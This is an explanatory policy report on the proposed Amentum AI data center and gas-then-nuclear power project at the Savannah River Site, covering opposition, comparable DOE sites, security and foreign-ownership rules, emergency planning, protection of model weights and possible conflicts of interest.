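Tom Clements, the director of SRS Watch, questioned whether the region needed the project. He told Exchange Monitor that a large gas pipeline from Georgia would "face significant challenges", and so would a reactor that might exist only as a concept. He has also argued that NNSA, as a weapons agency, lacks the expertise to run an energy project. The developer would build and operate everything, but NNSA would still have to judge whether the plans were realistic.

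Ben Cunningham, a senior attorney at the South Carolina Environmental Law Project, called the proposal "alarming". He was concerned about noise and air pollution, and about nuclear material passing into private hands. The seriousness of the second concern depends on the fuel. Private companies already run nearly all US power reactors on low-enriched uranium, which can't be used directly in a weapon. Plutonium fuel would make the concern more serious. SRS Watch asked whether the plan included a plutonium-fueled reactor, but NNSA has not named a fuel.

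Cunningham also said it was unclear whether any environmental review would take place. The solicitation requires the developer to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, but Trump's July 2025 permitting order could make the review less thorough.

All four people quoted in the article speak for a constituency or an organization, so the article is weak evidence of what most residents think. Clements said it was too early to tell whether opponents would sue, but he expected the groups that regularly take part in Public Service Commission cases to get involved.

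### Progress at the other sites

DOE's other sites have had mixed results. The table also includes Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Site | Developer | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River Site | Amentum | 1 GW data center; about 2 GW of gas, then nuclear | Selected July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW data center; 2 GW of gas and 2.6 GW of batteries | Selected July 2026; completion planned for 2031 |
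| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | DOE decided not to accept the proposals |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named | None announced | DOE asked for proposals in September 2025 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Not one of the four sites | Similar to Paducah | DOE announced a project in March 2026 |

Limited space may have put Oak Ridge at a disadvantage. Akers shows that DOE offered two separate plots there, of about 150 and 95 acres. Idaho had far more land to offer, but when ABC News described the program in late July 2026, it mentioned projects only at Paducah, Portsmouth and SRS.

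Paducah, where the process started last, is the most useful comparison. According to Nuclear News, DOE had still not issued the Paducah solicitation in early October 2025, and offers were due three weeks after those for SRS. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported the choice of developer on July 29, nine days after the SRS announcement, but the Paducah project was already much better defined than the one at SRS.

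Brookfield is an investment firm that manages more than $1 trillion, so it could almost certainly raise the money. At Paducah, NextEra, which also attended the SRS information day, will build and own the power plant. DOE has given a total cost and a completion date for the Paducah project, and state regulators must approve its agreement for electricity service. None of these points has been settled in public for SRS. Paducah's plan is also simpler because the project DOE chose will run on gas and batteries, although DOE had encouraged nuclear proposals there too.

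## Security on a nuclear weapons site

A commercial data center at SRS creates three separate security tasks. NNSA has to protect its weapons work from the project. Someone has to protect the data center and the AI models in it. The government also has to show that the project serves national security, and good fences and background checks aren't evidence that it does.

### Who may hold the lease

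NNSA limited the competition to companies organized in the United States and majority domestically owned, and required them to be reviewed for foreign influence. The ownership rule keeps a foreign company or government from directly controlling land on a weapons site. It still lets foreign investors hold a large minority stake, so the review has to address subtler influence, such as dependence on a foreign lender.

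For such a review at Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy (DOE) required each bidder to disclose foreign connections for itself and the other companies in its project. The bidder also had to certify that none of them was an "entity of concern", a legal category that includes companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. DOE could order a person or company off the project or reject the bid, and the bidder could not appeal.

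An SRS lease could last 50 years, so later changes of ownership matter as much as the developer's initial ownership. At Oak Ridge, the tenant has 15 business days to report a change such as a new foreign owner. DOE monitors the project throughout the lease and can end it if it finds a serious risk that it can't reduce. The tenant also needs written approval to transfer the lease, sublet the land or pledge its interest to a lender. The approval for pledges would be important at SRS because Amentum needs a great deal of outside money, and a lender might take over the project after a default.

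A rule on subletting would cover an AI company that rents a whole building, but perhaps not one that rents computing time over the internet. If NNSA wants a say in which customers use the computers, it will probably have to negotiate a separate term.

Ownership rules also do little about imported equipment. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese manufacturers. The law affects Amentum because it is a federal contractor, but might not affect a separate company set up to own the data center. Chips, transformers and cooling equipment would need their own rules.

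The ownership rule also does not prevent an American tenant from buying a foreign reactor. Amentum's two reactor partners are Rolls-Royce, which is British, and Westinghouse, which has Canadian owners. If either took a stake in the power plant, the foreign-influence review would cover that stake. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts foreign control of licensed reactors, although Congress relaxed that restriction for many allied countries in 2024.

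### Workers and networks

People working at the leased facilities would not need a security clearance, according to NNSA's answers to bidders, but they would have to follow the site's badging and access rules. A clearance, granted after a background investigation, allows someone to handle classified information or sensitive nuclear material, while a badge only controls entry. DOE protects its sites in layers, so a general site badge does not admit its holder to the areas where people work with tritium or plutonium.

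Requiring badges instead of security clearances is reasonable for a commercial project. Clearing thousands of construction workers would take a long time and give them access to information they don't need. The badging rules let NNSA know who is on the site and keep people out of areas they have no reason to enter. NNSA would still have to settle practical matters with Amentum, including visits by foreign technicians and access for emergency repairs.

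Security conditions at SRS differ from those at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy (DOE) described the Oak Ridge plots as having no site-specific access restrictions, partly because they lie outside the laboratory's fence. DOE still kept the right to enter the leased land, required the tenant to pay for any fence DOE considered necessary, and prohibited structures or activities that would harm site security. NNSA would have even more reason to include such terms in a lease at SRS.

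The company that runs SRS faces much stricter requirements than a tenant does. NNSA's *Update on the Savannah River Site Management and Operating Contract* (2026) includes draft bidding instructions that cover foreign ownership and the facility clearance a company needs before it can do classified work. The difference makes sense as long as the data center does only unclassified work.

NNSA also answered bidders' questions about cybersecurity reviews of network connections. These reviews are meant to prevent a commercial network with many outside customers from creating a path into government systems. The simplest solution is to keep the networks separate. At Oak Ridge, the tenant needs written approval before connecting to any electrical or utility system that DOE owns. Amentum and NNSA would still have to agree on who pays for the reviews, how long they take and whether changing equipment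 requires a new one.

The project could compete with the weapons work for labor, which security rules would not prevent. NNSA wants its next site operator to finish the plutonium processing facility by fiscal year 2035. If Amentum began building reactors around 2030, both projects would need welders, electricians and nuclear engineers in the same part of South Carolina at the same time. NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams promised to maintain "our commitment to mission delivery" when he announced Amentum's selection, but NNSA did not explain how it would divide scarce labor or give the weapons work priority.

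### Nuclear neighbors

New power plants and existing nuclear facilities can endanger each other, so safety rules require analysis of both risks. DOE requires the operator of a significant nuclear facility to study possible accidents, including those that start outside its buildings. A new gas plant or pipeline nearby would be a reason to update that study. An applicant for a reactor license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must, in turn, consider hazards from nearby industrial and military sites.

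This is more complicated at SRS because the gas plant and data center would be built first, so the reactors' designers would have to account for them as existing facilities nearby. A poorly placed gas plant could rule out good reactor sites. NNSA therefore needs at least a rough plan for the reactors before it approves the first buildings, even if nobody has chosen a reactor design.

Emergency planning zones are areas around a nuclear plant where authorities prepare to warn, shelter or evacuate people. Large US reactors have traditionally had a zone about 10 miles in radius for direct exposure to a radioactive release. A circle that size covers about 314 square miles, roughly the area of SRS. The zone around Plant Vogtle, across the Savannah River, already includes part of the site.

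Small reactors may need a much smaller emergency planning zone. Under a 2023 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a zone that ends at the plant's boundary if the applicant shows that people outside it would receive less than 1 rem of radiation over four days in an accident. (An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) Amentum's choice between small and large reactors could therefore change the emergency plan for the whole site, including the weapons facilities.

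That plan would also need to cover the data center's workers. An accident at an existing SRS facility might force them to shelter or leave, and an accident at a new reactor might force people in the weapons plants to do the same. A data center can run for some time with few staff, but a weapons plant may have to stop work. Bidders asked NNSA about emergency planning zones, which it addressed in its published answers.

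It is also undecided whether a reactor at SRS would need a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy (DOE) would have accepted either an NRC license or its own authorization. If NNSA allows the same choice at SRS, DOE could lease out the land, operate next to the reactor and regulate its safety. A license from the independent NRC would do more to reassure people who doubt that DOE would be strict with a project it is promoting.

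The safety and security evaluations that NNSA requires can't determine how far apart the facilities should be until a tract and a reactor design have been chosen.

### Protecting the data center

Supporters sometimes cite security as a selling point of SRS. State Representative Charlie Hartz told Exchange Monitor that the data center would be "in a place that's secure". The site offers some physical protection because it is large, the government owns the surrounding land, and visitors must pass access controls.

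The most valuable thing in an AI data center may be a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and a remote location does little to stop theft through a network or by an employee. A company may also run the same model in many data centers, so guarding the copy on a weapons site does not protect the others. Physical security would help a customer more if it kept particularly sensitive work only at SRS, but NNSA expects the data center to do mainly commercial computing.

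President Biden's January 2025 order dealt with this problem more directly. It required developers on federal sites to follow standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains, which were to cover model weights. It also provided for the government to evaluate the national security risks of models developed at the sites, and for developers to buy a share of their chips from American factories. These conditions could have made a federal site noticeably safer for a model than an ordinary data center. But DOE never signed a lease under them, so nobody knows how strictly it would have enforced them.

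President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The SRS solicitation still has rules on foreign influence, site access and network connections, but the summaries of NNSA's files mention no requirement to protect model weights or test models for dangerous abilities. Most of the known rules protect the site from the tenant. Unless the lease adds more rules, the companies that use the data center will largely decide how to protect their own models.

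Trump's May 2025 order on reactors uses the label "critical defense facility," which in federal electricity law refers to facilities that are important to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. The designation would therefore mainly help keep the electricity on. It would not set a standard for protecting AI models, and NNSA did not announce such a standard for the SRS project when it selected Amentum.

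Who would guard the buildings is also unsettled. The government already pays guards to protect its own facilities at SRS. If they also protected a private data center, NNSA would have to charge the tenant or subsidize it. If Amentum hired its own guards, NNSA would have to decide what they could do on a weapons site and who would take command in an emergency.

### The national security case

When NNSA opened the competition in September 2025, Williams predicted that the agency's own AI work would affect national security the way the Manhattan Project had in the 1940s. He described the SRS solicitation more modestly, as an example of a public-private partnership that speeds up scientific research.

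The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't fit the lease well. In that project, the government paid for the plants, controlled them and took everything they produced. At SRS, a private developer would own the data center and sell most of its computing to commercial customers. NNSA is not buying anything, so a lease by itself would bring it only rent and a data center nearby.

NNSA could still become a customer. Perkins Coie noted that the government is interested in buying advanced AI and found that possibility "particularly intriguing" at sites near national laboratories. But classified weapons work would require approved facilities and workers with security clearances, and NNSA has told bidders that workers at the leased facilities won't need clearances. Using the data center for classified work would require a separate, more secure section, and NNSA has not announced plans for one.

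The research partnership that NNSA wants with Savannah River National Laboratory is also limited. No summary of NNSA's solicitation mentions reserving a share of computing for the laboratory. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy sought projects that could support that laboratory's supercomputing, AI and quantum computing needs from as early as October 2028, but this was a goal and did not guarantee any particular amount of computing.

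NNSA is pursuing AI for weapons work through other channels. It runs its own supercomputers, and in a separate request under its long-term Genesis program, it asked companies and universities about classified AI for nuclear weapons development and nonproliferation. Responses were due on January 23, 2026. Williams's comparison suits this work much better than it suits a commercial lease.

A better argument for the SRS project is indirect. More computing capacity in the United States could help American companies compete with China, and new reactors would give the nuclear industry experience it badly needs. A data center on private land could provide most of these benefits too. The advantage specific to SRS would be that reactors are easier to build there, but Amentum has not yet publicly committed to a design. On-site power could also help the weapons plants during a grid failure, if NNSA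 negotiated a right to use it.

SRS Watch is suspicious of NNSA's role. In its July 2026 statement, the group asked, "why is the nuclear weapons part of DOE pushing this project?" and called the arrangement "a bit fishy". NNSA is handling the lease because it manages the site, an ordinary explanation that SRS Watch partly acknowledged. This doesn't show that the project helps the weapons program.

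The group also asked how the data center would fit with the Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus, a nuclear complex that the group says DOE wants to locate at SRS. The question is fair because safety and emergency planning would have to cover each new nuclear facility. Exchange Monitor's *S.C. nuclear watchdog has plenty of Savannah River data center questions* (2026) reported the group's criticism without a reply from NNSA. The closest thing to an official answer is Williams's statement that the partnership would strengthen national security and "make productive use of federal land".

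### Amentum's other work at SRS

Amentum is already involved in both cleanup and weapons work at SRS. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists an Amentum company, with BWXT and Fluor, as a partner in Savannah River Mission Completion, which handles the radioactive waste in the underground tanks. The partnership's contract runs until October 2031. Amentum valued it at $21 billion when the team won it in 2021, although Amentum's own share will be smaller.

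Amentum (2026) announced on June 11 that the site operator, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, had hired it for weapons work, to design the Tritium Finishing Facility. NNSA selected Amentum for the data center less than six weeks later. As of July 2026, Amentum was also a partner in the company that ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an NNSA weapons laboratory.

From this experience, Amentum knows the site and its safety rules, and it has people who are used to working under them. But it may also have known things about SRS that other bidders did not, and it is now negotiating a lease with NNSA while depending on the agency for other business. These are reasons for NNSA to explain how it kept the competition fair, though neither is evidence of favoritism.

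A sharper conflict could arise if Amentum became part of the next site operator. The operator provides shared services and helps manage the land, so Amentum could review requests from its own data center project. NNSA (2026) reported in August that it was evaluating proposals submitted in May for the operating contract, but it did not name the bidders.

In March, a source told Exchange Monitor of rumors that Bechtel, Fluor, Atkins, Huntington Ingalls and BWX Technologies were competing. Amentum was not on that list, but rumors often miss junior partners. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Bechtel, Fluor Teams Pursue Savannah River Ops Contract, Sources Say* (2021) reported that Amentum was a partner in one of the teams seeking an earlier version of the contract. Its role in the present competition, if any, is unknown.

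Federal purchasing rules require agencies to identify and address conflicts of interest among contractors. These rules apply to the operating contract, but a land lease is not a purchase, so NNSA may need to put equivalent protections in the lease. NNSA could keep Amentum's employees out of decisions about the data center, restrict what the company's project teams share with each other, and have federal staff approve permits and prices. It has not announced any such arrangement.
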